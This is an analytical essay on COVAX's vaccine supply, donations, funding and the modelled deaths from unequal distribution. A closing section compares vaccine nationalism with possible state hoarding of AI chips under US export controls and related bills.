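COVAX depended too heavily on the Serum Institute. In the allocation rounds covering the first five months of 2021, the Serum Institute was to supply 64% of the doses, AstraZeneca's other factories 30% and Pfizer 6%. The Serum Institute was making AstraZeneca's vaccine, so one product accounted for about 94% of the total, although COVAX would later describe its portfolio of 11 vaccine candidates as the largest in the world.

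When India stopped exports, COVAX had no quick replacement. It signed with Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson in May 2021 and with three Chinese companies in June and July. Some of these vaccines still lacked the WHO's emergency listing, and Moderna agreed to supply only small amounts that year. The extra capacity that Gavi and the Gates Foundation had paid for helped India vaccinate its own people instead.

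People had warned of an export ban, and UNICEF had already had trouble getting protective equipment out of India. *Rapid and Equitable Access to Medical Countermeasures* (Glassman, Guzman and colleagues, 2022) says that COVAX concentrated its orders in India to get the lowest possible price. Cooper and colleagues are more forgiving because they doubt that any other company would have supplied as much in the first half of 2021. Both may be right, since COVAX may have had no alternative by early 2021 but might have had one if someone had spent more on factories elsewhere in mid-2020. Glassman and colleagues recommend subsidising production in smaller countries, which can meet their own needs sooner and then export. South Korea did this in 2021, though its vaccines cost more than India's.

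### The turn to donated doses

After the experience of 2009, COVAX's designers left donations out of the plan. But in late 2020, rich governments began asking Gavi how they might donate or resell doses they would not need. COVAX published principles for donations that December but did little else to prepare. After India halted exports, COVAX badly needed donated doses, and they made up about half of what it delivered in 2021.

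Each donation required an agreement between the donor, the manufacturer and Gavi on liability and other matters. COVAX then had to find countries that had approved the vaccine, wanted it and could store it. Staff worked out many of these procedures only after governments had offered the doses, which caused delays when vaccine was scarcest.

Some donations arrived shortly before they expired. Health ministries were supposed to get three months' notice before receiving an allocation, so that they could train staff and plan clinics. They often got much less, and some refused doses or could not use them in time. Some donors also specified which countries should receive their vaccine, which could make it harder for COVAX to share doses fairly. Others gave away vaccine that their own citizens did not want. Germany said in 2021 that it would donate its remaining AstraZeneca doses, after reports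 of severe side effects had made Germans reluctant to take them.

COVAX staff who worked with recipient countries said they felt pressure to get donations accepted even where there was little demand. Other staff dispute this. Low demand mattered less to the donors, because they could count the doses as development aid and avoid questions about why they had ordered so many.

An American donation worked better. In June 2021 the United States arranged for Pfizer to make 500 million doses for COVAX, and in September it doubled the number. The American government paid for some of the doses and COVAX paid for the rest. Because Pfizer was making them for COVAX, countries could plan around them, which they could not do with another government's surplus. But the doses required special syringes and extremely cold storage, which many countries did not have.

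Supply recovered only after the months when it would have helped most. By early 2022, COVAX had access to as many as 4 billion doses, but demand was falling and COVAX was trying to get out of purchase commitments that could have cost it billions of dollars.

### Would earlier money have been enough?

Gavi has argued that a lack of money delayed its early contracts. On this view the model was sound, and a future COVAX would work if it had funds ready when a pandemic began. The dates give this argument some support, as does Agarwal and Reed's estimate that late signing caused most of the delay in deliveries to low- and middle-income countries. They propose a purchasing fund that could draw on a credit line from the first day of a pandemic. Glassman and colleagues add that development banks would not lend for vaccines that regulators had not yet approved. Poorer countries therefore could not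 borrow to make the early payments that had secured rich countries places in the queue.

The evidence from inside COVAX is less clear. Some senior officials told the evaluators that a shortage of cash never held up a finished contract, while others said it had. COVAX signed contracts with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson months after it had substantial funds, so something else must have delayed those two. The evaluators mention Gavi's caution about risk, its inexperience with deals of this size and manufacturers' reluctance to sell. Agarwal and Reed's estimate also leaves out COVAX's own contracts and relies on those between manufacturers and individual governments.

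Nor did signing early guarantee delivery. COVAX's earliest contract was with the Serum Institute, and the export halt cut off those doses.

More money might also have set off a bidding war. COVAX paid about $6.75 per dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. $10 billion would buy about 1.5 billion doses at COVAX's price but only about 480 million at the rich countries' price. Rich governments could easily have afforded to raise their offers again. Glassman and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think earlier orders could have led companies to build more capacity. Vaccine prices stayed steady or fell in 2021 even as orders accelerated, which is some evidence for their view.

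Early money would therefore have helped most if COVAX had spent it on new factories in several countries, since rich governments would probably have outbid it for the output of existing ones.

### Sharing technology instead of doses

Other critics argue that no amount of money would have made a voluntary pool work. COVAX needed elected leaders to let foreigners be vaccinated before their own voters, at a time of rising nationalism, and it could not compel them to do so. The ACT-Accelerator evaluation similarly called COVAX "too ambitious" for expecting rich countries to buy through it.

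These critics argue that governments should have made companies share their vaccine technology with manufacturers in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Each region could then have put its own people first without taking doses from anyone else. Governments would have had to overcome the drug industry's opposition, but without asking their voters to wait longer for vaccines. They had some leverage over the companies, because public money had paid for much of the research and the United States could use the Defense Production Act to demand technical information. The critics also point to HIV drugs, whose prices fell by 99% once manufacturers in poorer countries could make them.

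In May 2020, the WHO and several governments set up a voluntary pool for sharing COVID-19 technology. No major company had licensed a vaccine through it by the end of 2021. India and South Africa proposed waiving intellectual property rules, and the United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021. The World Trade Organization did not adopt one until June 2022, after negotiators had narrowed it considerably.

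A patent waiver alone would probably have added little vaccine in 2021, because it would not have given other manufacturers the original companies' know-how. Cooper and colleagues note that few companies could make new vaccines to international standards, and that almost all of them were already making COVID-19 vaccines. Training and equipping others would have taken several years. New factories would also have competed for the bags and filters that existing factories were already short of.

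This objection is weaker against compulsory technology transfer, which would have included the know-how. Brazil's experience suggests what a transfer could achieve. In June 2020 its government arranged for two public institutes to make vaccines from AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac. AstraZeneca's partner first filled vials with imported material and later learned to make the active ingredient itself. By the end of 2021 such arrangements had supplied 55% of Brazil's doses, compared with 3% from COVAX. But Brazil already had experienced manufacturers, spent about $350 million on the AstraZeneca transfer and had partners willing to teach. A company acting under a court order might teach much less well.

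AstraZeneca's licence to the Serum Institute is another example of a successful technology transfer, and it supports the critics' point about nationalism. The licence greatly increased production, but India used the vaccine at home first. This helped India but not countries without a factory. Most African countries would have had to rely on a neighbour's exports even if technology sharing had gone to plan.

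Compulsory sharing also faced a political obstacle. The governments that could compel companies to share had bought most of the early vaccine, and several of them opposed the waiver. They showed little willingness to share either doses or technology, though they might have found technology easier to share.

Governments had the most influence over companies in 2020, when the companies wanted government funding, and could have made technology transfer a condition of it. CEPI attached access conditions to its grants to Novavax and the Chinese company Clover, but neither company's vaccine was ready in early 2021. Oxford University, which owned the rights to the vaccine it developed, got AstraZeneca to commit to supplying poorer countries. That vaccine made up most of the doses COVAX delivered in its first months.

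## What COVAX delivered and what unequal distribution cost

COVAX had delivered almost 1 billion doses by the end of 2021, about half of what its founders had planned. Most of the missing doses were meant for richer members rather than poor countries.

| Group | Target for the end of 2021 | Delivered by the end of 2021 | Delivered by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC countries | 950 million | 833 million | Almost 1.8 billion |
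| Self-financing participants | Up to 950 million | About 120 million | Over 200 million |
| Humanitarian buffer | Up to 100 million | Under 2.5 million | Almost 2.5 million |
| Total | Up to 2 billion | Almost 1 billion | Almost 2 billion |

The targets come from Gavi's *A preliminary assessment of COVAX’s impact in lower-income countries* (2023), and the delivery figures come from RTI International. Subtracting the AMC doses from the 2021 total leaves roughly 120 million doses for self-financing participants.

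Self-financing participants account for about 80% of the shortfall. Some, such as Canada and the UK, lost little because they had more than enough vaccine from their own contracts, but others had counted on COVAX. *The COVID-19 pandemic and access to vaccines in Latin America* notes that self-financing countries there received only part of what COVAX bought, and suggests that this may have strained their relations with the Pan American Health Organization.

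Refugees and displaced people lost the most proportionally. The humanitarian buffer, a reserve for people national programmes might miss, sent doses only to Iran and Uganda. RTI International puts the buffer's target at 50 million doses and Gavi puts it at 100 million, but by either figure at least 95% of the doses never arrived.

The main harm to the AMC countries was delay. They were only 117 million doses short at the end of 2021, and COVAX closed that gap by the middle of January. By September 2021, COVAX had distributed 190 million doses, 4% of all those administered worldwide. *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters* puts the total at 311 million by October, so about two-thirds of the year's deliveries came in roughly the last three months, after the more contagious Delta variant had spread through much of the world.

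India's export halt caused much of the delay, but the doses India kept saved lives there. Gavi estimates that India's vaccination campaign prevented 3.6 million deaths in 2021, and that the Serum Institute's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine accounted for over 80% of the vaccinations. Gavi's board had planned to give India about 240 million doses through COVAX anyway. The deaths in countries that waited for Indian vaccine were therefore a loss to those countries but not a net loss to the world.

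By the end of 2023, COVAX had supplied almost 13% of the vaccine doses distributed worldwide, but 74% of those that reached low-income countries. It delivered 0.45 doses per person in those countries, compared with 0.15 from all other sources.

### Coverage in rich and poor countries

Poor countries started vaccinating a few months after rich ones, but the gap grew much wider. *Global disparities in the introduction, scale-up, and effectiveness evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines* ranked countries by national income and found that the poorest quarter introduced vaccines a median of over 70 days later than the richest. The poorest countries were also less likely to fully vaccinate 40% of their people, and those that did took over 11 months longer.

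RTI International dates the first vaccination in a low-income country to February 2022. This must be a mistake, probably for February 2021. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) lists campaigns that began in Rwanda and Afghanistan in February 2021 and in Uganda and Mozambique that March.

The table shows the share of people who had completed their first course of vaccine, usually two doses. The December 2021 figures come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) and exclude China. RTI International's figures for health workers and older adults run to 2023 and cover only countries that reported data.

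| Income group | Whole population, 8 December 2021 | Health workers, by 2023 | Older adults, by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 89% or more | 95% |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 89% or more | Over 75% |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 89% or more | Over 75% |
| Low | 3.6% | 66% | 39% |

Vaccination coverage in low-income countries reached 25% by the end of 2022, then almost stopped rising. In May 2023 it was 27%, compared with a world average of 66%, according to the COVID-19 Vaccine Delivery Partnership (2023).

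Low whole-population coverage rates can make the harm look greater than it was, because poor countries tend to have young populations and COVID-19 mostly killed older people. Gavi points out that many AMC countries could have reached the WHO's 70% goal only by vaccinating children and adolescents. COVAX's first goal was to protect the fifth of the population at highest risk, and low-income countries as a group passed 20% coverage during 2022. But most older people in those countries still had not completed a first course by 2023, so many doses must have gone to people at lower risk.

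### How many lives the vaccines saved

Nobody can count the deaths that vaccines prevented, so researchers estimate them with epidemic models. Watson and colleagues modelled 185 countries and territories. They first estimated how easily the virus must have been spreading in each one to cause the deaths that occurred, given the vaccinations people had received. They then kept those estimates and ran the model again without vaccines. The additional deaths in the second run are their estimate of the deaths that vaccines prevented.

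Vaccines prevented an estimated 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021, out of 31.4 million that would otherwise have occurred. This estimate uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, because many countries record only some of their COVID-19 deaths. Using official COVID-19 deaths gives a lower estimate of 14.4 million. Low-income countries had about a tenth of the people in the model but only about 180,000 of the 19.8 million deaths prevented, less than 1%.

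On average, 10,000 doses prevented 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income countries. Rich countries have more old people, and they had better access to the more effective mRNA vaccines. The average for rich countries combines doses for people in their eighties with doses for people in their twenties. Sharing would mostly have moved the doses for younger people, so the higher average doesn't justify leaving those doses where they were.

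The no-vaccine run also exaggerates the benefit to rich countries. Many of them reopened because their people had vaccines, but in the model they reopen anyway. Without vaccines, their governments would probably have kept restrictions longer, and more people would have stayed at home.

In separate modelling commissioned by Gavi, Imperial College London, where Watson and colleagues were based, estimated that COVAX's doses had prevented 857,000 deaths in AMC countries by the end of 2021 and 2.7 million by the end of 2022. In 2021 COVAX supplied 24% of these countries' doses but accounted for only 13% of the deaths that vaccination prevented there, probably because many of its doses arrived late in the year. Gavi's figures imply that about 660,000 of the 2.7 million prevented deaths, roughly a quarter, were in Africa, although RTI International writes that most were.

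The 2.7 million figure is the number of deaths prevented by doses that came through COVAX. It is not the number of additional people who would have died without COVAX, because some countries would have obtained vaccines elsewhere. The figure is probably closest to COVAX's real contribution in the poorest countries, which had the fewest alternatives. In low-income countries, COVAX doses prevented 75% of the 483,000 deaths averted by vaccines by the end of 2022.

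### How many more lives wider vaccination could have saved

Watson and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if countries had met the official goals for 2021. COVAX aimed to fully vaccinate 20% of the eligible population in each AMC country, and 41 of the countries in the model missed that goal. Meeting it would have prevented another 156,900 deaths, about half of them in low-income countries. The WHO aimed for 40% in every country, and 96 countries and territories fell short. Meeting the WHO's goal would have prevented 599,300 more deaths and more than doubled the number of lives saved in low-income countries.

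Both figures are Watson and colleagues' results, though RTI International credits them to Wells and Galvani, who wrote a short article in the same journal. In the first scenario, Watson and colleagues gave extra doses to the countries that fell short of 20% and took none from other countries. RTI International incorrectly says that no country in this scenario went beyond 20% until every country had reached it.

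COVAX's goal was nearly within reach. Based on Watson and colleagues' figures, about 100 million more people needed a full course, which would have raised the number vaccinated outside China by only 4%. That would have taken about 200 million doses, roughly as many as EU members had received but not administered by the end of 2021. Those doses would have had to arrive much earlier to do the same good.

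The estimate of 156,900 is low partly because the model keeps each country's original start date. Watson and colleagues multiplied the number of vaccinations throughout the year, so a country that gave no doses before April 2021 still gives none before then in the model. Starting earlier would have vaccinated people before the Delta wave.

Gozzi and colleagues studied the effects of vaccination speed and start date separately in 20 poorer countries. If these countries had vaccinated as fast as the United States, they would have prevented 54–94% of their deaths in the year to October 2021. Indonesia alone would have had 149,000 fewer deaths. If the countries had started on the same day as the United States but received no more doses, they would have prevented 6–50% of deaths. Morocco, which had vaccinated more than half its people by October, would have halved its deaths by starting earlier.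 Zambia would have prevented only about 4,000 deaths because it had so little vaccine.

The comparison with the United States shows how much protection these countries lacked, but vaccinating at the American pace was not a realistic alternative. It would have required enough doses to exist and clinics in Uganda or Afghanistan to give them as quickly as American clinics did.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) avoided the first of these problems by keeping the world's total supply fixed. In its full-sharing scenario, 152 countries pooled their vaccine from the start of 2021, divided it according to how many eligible people each still had to vaccinate, and vaccinated their oldest people first. This would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year, if people and governments had otherwise behaved as they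 did.

If doses had been shared between countries by population alone, deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income ones. If age and vulnerability had also been taken into account, high-income countries would have kept more doses for their older people. Deaths there would then have risen by 16%, while deaths in low-income countries would have fallen by 30%.

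Moore and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which countries that gave up vaccine reopened more slowly to compensate. The global death rate for 2020 and 2021 combined fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000, or about 3.6 million fewer deaths. Much of this gain depends on the assumption that new variants appear only after enough people have been infected, so that fewer infections delay Delta. The link is plausible, but nobody knows how many infections it would have taken for Delta to appear. Voters also probably would not have accepted longer restrictions so that their government could send vaccine abroad.

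Sharing late would have achieved much less. Moore and colleagues tested scenarios in which countries gave away vaccine only after offering two doses to everyone over 65, everyone over 40, or everyone eligible. Most of the benefit disappeared in the last two, because few countries had finished vaccinating their over-40s before the middle of 2021, and by then many people in poor countries had already caught the virus. A government could have protected its own most vulnerable people first and still done a lot of good by sharing, but it would have had to start once its over-65s had their doses.

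### Why the estimates differ

The models disagree mainly because they compare what happened with different alternatives.

| Source | Alternative to what happened | Further deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Extra doses to reach 20% coverage in AMC countries | 156,900 |
| Watson and colleagues | Extra doses to reach 40% coverage in every country | 599,300 |
| Moore and colleagues | Same doses, shared from January 2021 | 1.3 million |
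| Moore and colleagues | Same doses, shared, with slower reopening | About 3.6 million |

In these models, sharing the existing doses from January onward saved more lives than adding doses to late campaigns. This fits Gozzi and colleagues' finding that an earlier start alone could prevent many deaths.

The result also depends on which deaths a study counts. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* estimates that meeting the 40% goal would have raised the number of excess deaths prevented in 2021 from 4.3 million to 9.5 million. The additional 5.2 million is almost nine times Watson and colleagues' figure for the same goal, but it includes deaths that the pandemic caused indirectly. Only about 400,000 of the 5.2 million are deaths from the disease itself, which is much closer to Watson and colleagues' result.

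Moore and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 million deaths is the most useful measure of the harm from unequal distribution, because their scenario changes who gets the vaccine but keeps the total supply the same. It probably overstates how many deaths governments could have prevented in 2021. The model assumes that 90% of people over 60 and 80% of younger people everywhere would accept vaccination, and that every country could deliver the doses it received. On the other hand, the model leaves out the possibility that sharing might have encouraged governments to pay for more production. A realistic figure could well be several hundred thousand deaths.

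Developing vaccines faster might have saved more lives than sharing them better. CEPI's *100 days to save eight million lives* (2024) reports modelling, also from Imperial, in which having effective vaccines within 100 days would have prevented over 8 million deaths. Lower-middle-income countries would have benefited most. CEPI campaigns for the 100-day goal, and the estimate depends on countries getting the vaccine into use quickly. Still, it supports the case for heavy early spending on vaccines, whoever receives the first doses.

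### The economic cost

Unequal access to vaccines could also hurt rich economies, because they trade with countries still fighting the virus. *COVID-19 and the Cost of Vaccine Nationalism* (Hafner, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) estimated this cost. The study, first published in November 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation, used a model of the world economy in which countries buy from and invest in one another. The baseline was a world where every country had vaccinated enough people for hotels, shops, transport and other businesses with close personal contact to recover.

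The world would have lost $1,232 billion a year compared with that baseline if only the countries then developing vaccines had vaccinated their populations. The loss would have been $153 billion if only the lowest-income countries had gone without, and high-income countries, China, India and Russia would have borne $119 billion of it. Oxfam estimated that supplying the poorest countries would cost about $25 billion, so the richer countries would have gained about $4.80 for every dollar they spent.

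This forecast was made before any large trial had shown that a vaccine worked. It assumed that contact-heavy businesses would stay depressed until people were vaccinated. But when the WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023, barely a quarter of people in low-income countries had completed a first course. Losses on the scale of the forecast probably did not last as long as the gap in vaccination coverage.

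Even if the forecast had been right, self-interest might not have been enough to make governments pay. The return of $4.80 is shared among all the richer countries. A country that received a tenth of it would get back only 48 cents for each extra dollar it gave on its own. Each government would therefore do better if the others paid, so the Hafner study's case for generosity works only if they agree to pay together.

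### Delivery, health workers and demand

Vaccine supply stopped being the main limit in 2022, but coverage in low-income countries stayed low, partly because countries had trouble getting and spending money to deliver doses from airports to people. Gavi raised about $1.6 billion for this, which many officials RTI International interviewed thought was plenty. But the money was not available when the first vaccines arrived, and countries had spent only a small part of it by the end of 2021. In Côte d'Ivoire, every partner had to sign off on spending, so the government and its partners looked for money elsewhere. Indonesia stopped applying after the first round because the forms took so much work and the money went to international agencies instead of its health ministry.

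This was partly a fault in COVAX's original plan, which focused much more on buying vaccines than on using them. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* describes a review of the wider ACT-Accelerator in which almost two-thirds of respondents thought nobody should copy its operating model. They complained of too little focus on delivery, among other things, but gave COVAX's work on vaccine access in AMC countries 7.5 out of 10, the survey's highest score.

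Health systems in poor countries also had little practice at vaccinating adults. Their programmes were for children, whose parents already knew when and where to bring them. Cameroon and Indonesia had never run a large adult campaign. Zambia had too few health workers and moved some to COVID-19 centres. In Somalia, most vaccine sent outside the capital had to go by air because of bad roads and fighting, and officials asked elders to negotiate access to areas held by the armed group al-Shabaab.

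These obstacles were serious, but money and political attention could reduce them. In the 34 countries that got extra delivery help from January 2022, average coverage rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023. Tanzania went from 2% to 54% and Somalia from 5% to 41%, helped by a single-dose vaccine that suited people who might not see a health worker twice. More doses were also arriving, so the extra help doesn't account for all of the increase.

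Cameroon had less success. It increased its vaccination teams from 1,900 to 6,000, yet RTI International reports that coverage rose only from 5% to 11% around one of its campaigns. Many people distrusted the vaccine, and in conflict areas they also distrusted the government. Campaigners there avoided mentioning the government and relied on the reputations of the UN and the WHO.

Hesitancy was a problem in all six countries that RTI International studied closely, but late supply probably made it worse. People interviewed for the evaluation remembered strong demand everywhere in 2021, which faded over the next two years as the pandemic changed. Moore and colleagues suggest that earlier campaigns might have gone better, because public distrust of vaccines was growing. Low uptake in 2022 therefore doesn't prove that poor countries could not have used more vaccine a year earlier, though we can't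 assume that every extra dose in 2021 would have reached someone.

Late COVID-19 vaccination campaigns also drew effort away from routine vaccination. Côte d'Ivoire paid daily allowances to staff who gave COVID-19 vaccines but not to those who gave routine ones. Between 2019 and 2022, its measles vaccination coverage fell from 71% to 62%. The pandemic disrupted health care in many ways, so the allowances may explain only part of the fall. By 2022 many adults had some immunity from infection, so in some districts a nurse might have saved more lives by vaccinating children against measles than by giving COVID-19 vaccines.

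## Could states hoard AI chips and computing power?

People who fear that governments will hoard AI chips argue that, because leaders present AI as a matter of national survival, officials come to see the chips that run it as strategic assets. Governments would then secure chips for users at home first, and other countries would get what is left.

American politicians and campaigners already make the first part of this argument. In July 2026 Republican Senator Jim Banks said the winner of an AI race with China would "determine the future of global military superiority", in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH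 Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new chip controls that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The council's staff had also worked on the American plan for sharing vaccines in 2020.

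Fewer people argue that other countries will be left short. The investor Ian Hogarth came close in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, which predicted that governments would see AI as a source of national power and protect their own AI companies. The Chinese government, which is not a neutral party, has called American chip bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

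Few writers on chips compare them with vaccines, and comparisons with weapons are more common. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains a bill that would give Congress the same kind of oversight of chip exports as it has of arms sales.

Discussions of chip hoarding often fail to distinguish three practices that leave different people without chips: denying chips to a rival, making companies serve domestic buyers first, and buying up supply in advance. Governments do the first two, and private companies do most of the third.

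### Keeping chips from China

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The machines for making them come from American, Japanese and Dutch firms. This gives the United States and its allies a great deal of control over who gets advanced chips, and since October 2022 the US government has used that control to limit China's supply.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted the world's countries into tiers with different licensing terms. American chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States came close to rationing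 chips worldwide, then backed away partly because its own companies wanted to sell them.

The interim final rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals with a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips rent time on them in another country. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo.

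The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate. Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip that the United States allows into China under licence, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving these customers.

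The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had decided these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. But qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. A Malaysian company building a data centre near Kuala Lumpur would therefore have to wait for a licence that a qualifying American company building one nearby wouldn't need.

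Smuggling is a real problem. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. Even so, the exclusion gives American companies an advantage over local companies in five countries that are not American adversaries. People in those countries may get as much computing power, but foreigners will own more of it.

Congress may soon add its own restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress at least 30 days before licensing the sale of H200-class chips to China or another "country of concern", and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. This power would be limited, because the president could veto the resolution. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions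 to block arms sales since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale.

The bill's outright ban on more powerful chips would matter more. It would cover chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. The Senate shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a July article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. As of 4 December, however, negotiators had not released the final text, and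 neither chamber had voted on it.

Unlike vaccine contracts, these controls do not reserve chips for anyone. As long as factories cannot make more chips, each chip denied to China is available to another buyer. This could shorten the wait for India or Nigeria, although the buyers who pay most would probably get the chips first.

A companion bill, the MATCH Act, might have the opposite effect. It would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines in China and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls. If Chinese factories made fewer chips as a result, countries that the American companies neglected could lose a possible second supplier.

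### Putting American buyers first

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which Banks introduced with three Democrats and two other Republicans, would have given American buyers a right of first refusal on chips intended for export. A company that wanted a licence to sell data-centre chips to a country of concern would first have had to announce the planned sale publicly. American buyers would then have had at least 15 business days to request the chips, and those who did would have had priority if they took "material steps" towards the purchase within another 15 business days.

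Suppose a chipmaker wants to sell 100,000 chips to a Chinese company. It announces the sale, and an American cloud company asks for 40,000 and signs a contract within the time limit. The chipmaker can then apply for a licence to export the other 60,000. About six weeks could pass before the government looked at the application.

The chipmaker would also have to certify that no American customer was waiting longer than normal for these chips or for comparable ones made in a similar way, that it could foresee no such backlog over the next 12 months, and that it was not offering foreigners better terms. The government would have to refuse any application that lacked these certificates. In a shortage, the backlog condition would matter more than the right of first refusal, because if even one American company had been waiting longer than normal for its order, the chipmaker could not export any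 of the 60,000 chips, even if no American had wanted them.

Of these measures, the GAIN AI Act comes closest to American vaccine policy, but it is milder in two ways. A supplier had to fill priority-rated vaccine orders first and could not charge more for them. Under the bill, American buyers would have had to pay the going price, and officials could not have chosen among them. The bill also applied only to sales to certain countries, whereas priority ratings put American vaccine orders ahead of everyone else's, including close allies'.

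The bill defined countries of concern as those under an American arms embargo or on a short list of states facing wider sanctions, plus Hong Kong and Macau. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, by far the most important buyer among them, and Sudan, one of the world's poorest countries. Buyers elsewhere, such as a university in Kenya or a company in Vietnam, would have kept their place in the queue.

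A less prominent part of the GAIN AI Act would have affected many more countries. It offered "trusted" American companies an exemption from some licences for sending chips to countries that were not of concern. To qualify, companies had to keep ownership and control of the chips and put no more than half of their total computing power outside the United States. They could still have applied for licences in the normal way, but the clause would have rewarded large cloud companies for keeping at least half of their computing power at home, whatever the needs of users elsewhere.

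Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argued that American companies should not have to wait for chips while their Chinese competitors were buying them. If chips are scarce and the two countries are competing over AI, a sale to China both helps a rival and delays an American buyer. Supporters could also argue that the bill would cost chipmakers little, since they would still sell every chip.

The bill would also have given an American AI company a reason to order chips it did not need, just to keep them from a Chinese competitor. It required the Commerce Department to write rules for requests "not made in good faith", but officials would have found it very hard to tell whether an order was spiteful or cautious. Governments that ordered six vaccines in 2020 could also say that they were only being careful.

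Opponents of export limits objected more broadly that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers grow. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, according to Khawam. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

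Much of the idea survived in a regulation meant to make exports easier. Since 15 January 2026, the US government has considered sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of refusing nearly all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to show that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States, and to certify that it will not take factory capacity anywhere in the world away from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

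The Office of Senator Jim Banks says this rule includes the GAIN AI Act's core principles. That seems fair, because the rule puts American buyers' orders first, though it doesn't require a public offer to them.

| Measure | What it does | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Would let American buyers claim chips before companies export them to countries of concern | Left out of the defence bill in 2025 |
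| January 2026 rule | Allows some H200-class sales to China if American orders do not suffer | In force |
| November 2026 rule | Requires licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely, and for chips going to five more countries | In force since 19 November, open to comment until January 2027 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban Blackwell-class sales to countries of concern for 18 months and let Congress review others | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill, not yet law |

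American law therefore already gives domestic buyers priority for AI chips, but only over buyers in China and Macau. To resemble vaccine nationalism, the law would also have to cover sales to countries that are not rivals. Officials could easily draft this change by using the same certificate with a longer list of countries, but it would be harder to pass because chipmakers would lose sales in friendly markets and allied governments would object, as they did to the AI Diffusion Rule.

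### Companies that buy ahead

Most AI computing power was already in a few countries before any of these measures existed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 large AI computing systems and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the sample covered only a fraction of the world's capacity. The *New York Times* reported in June 2025 that Oxford University researchers had found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries.

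Export controls probably explain part of China's low share, but they cannot explain why most countries had no such data centre. A better explanation is that private companies build where they have money, power supplies and customers. Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80% of the computing performance in their sample in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. In the vaccine shortage, by contrast, governments were the largest early buyers.

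Companies can also reserve supply long before they need it. AI data centres, phones and ordinary computers all use memory chips, which hold the data that processors work on. If AI companies sign contracts for a large part of the output, for example, phone makers have to pay more for the rest or make fewer phones.

Many people in poorer countries get online with cheap phones, so a shortage of memory chips could keep some of them from using AI even if data centres elsewhere had enough capacity to serve them.

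But a large order of AI chips is not necessarily hoarding. An idle chip loses its owner money every day, because it goes out of date and could be rented out, whereas a vaccine dose cost a rich country almost nothing to keep in a freezer. Cloud companies therefore have good reason to use the chips they buy, and some of their customers are abroad. They might still order too many, either to protect their place in the queue or to keep a competitor out. Outsiders can rarely check, because these contracts are usually as secret as the vaccine contracts were.

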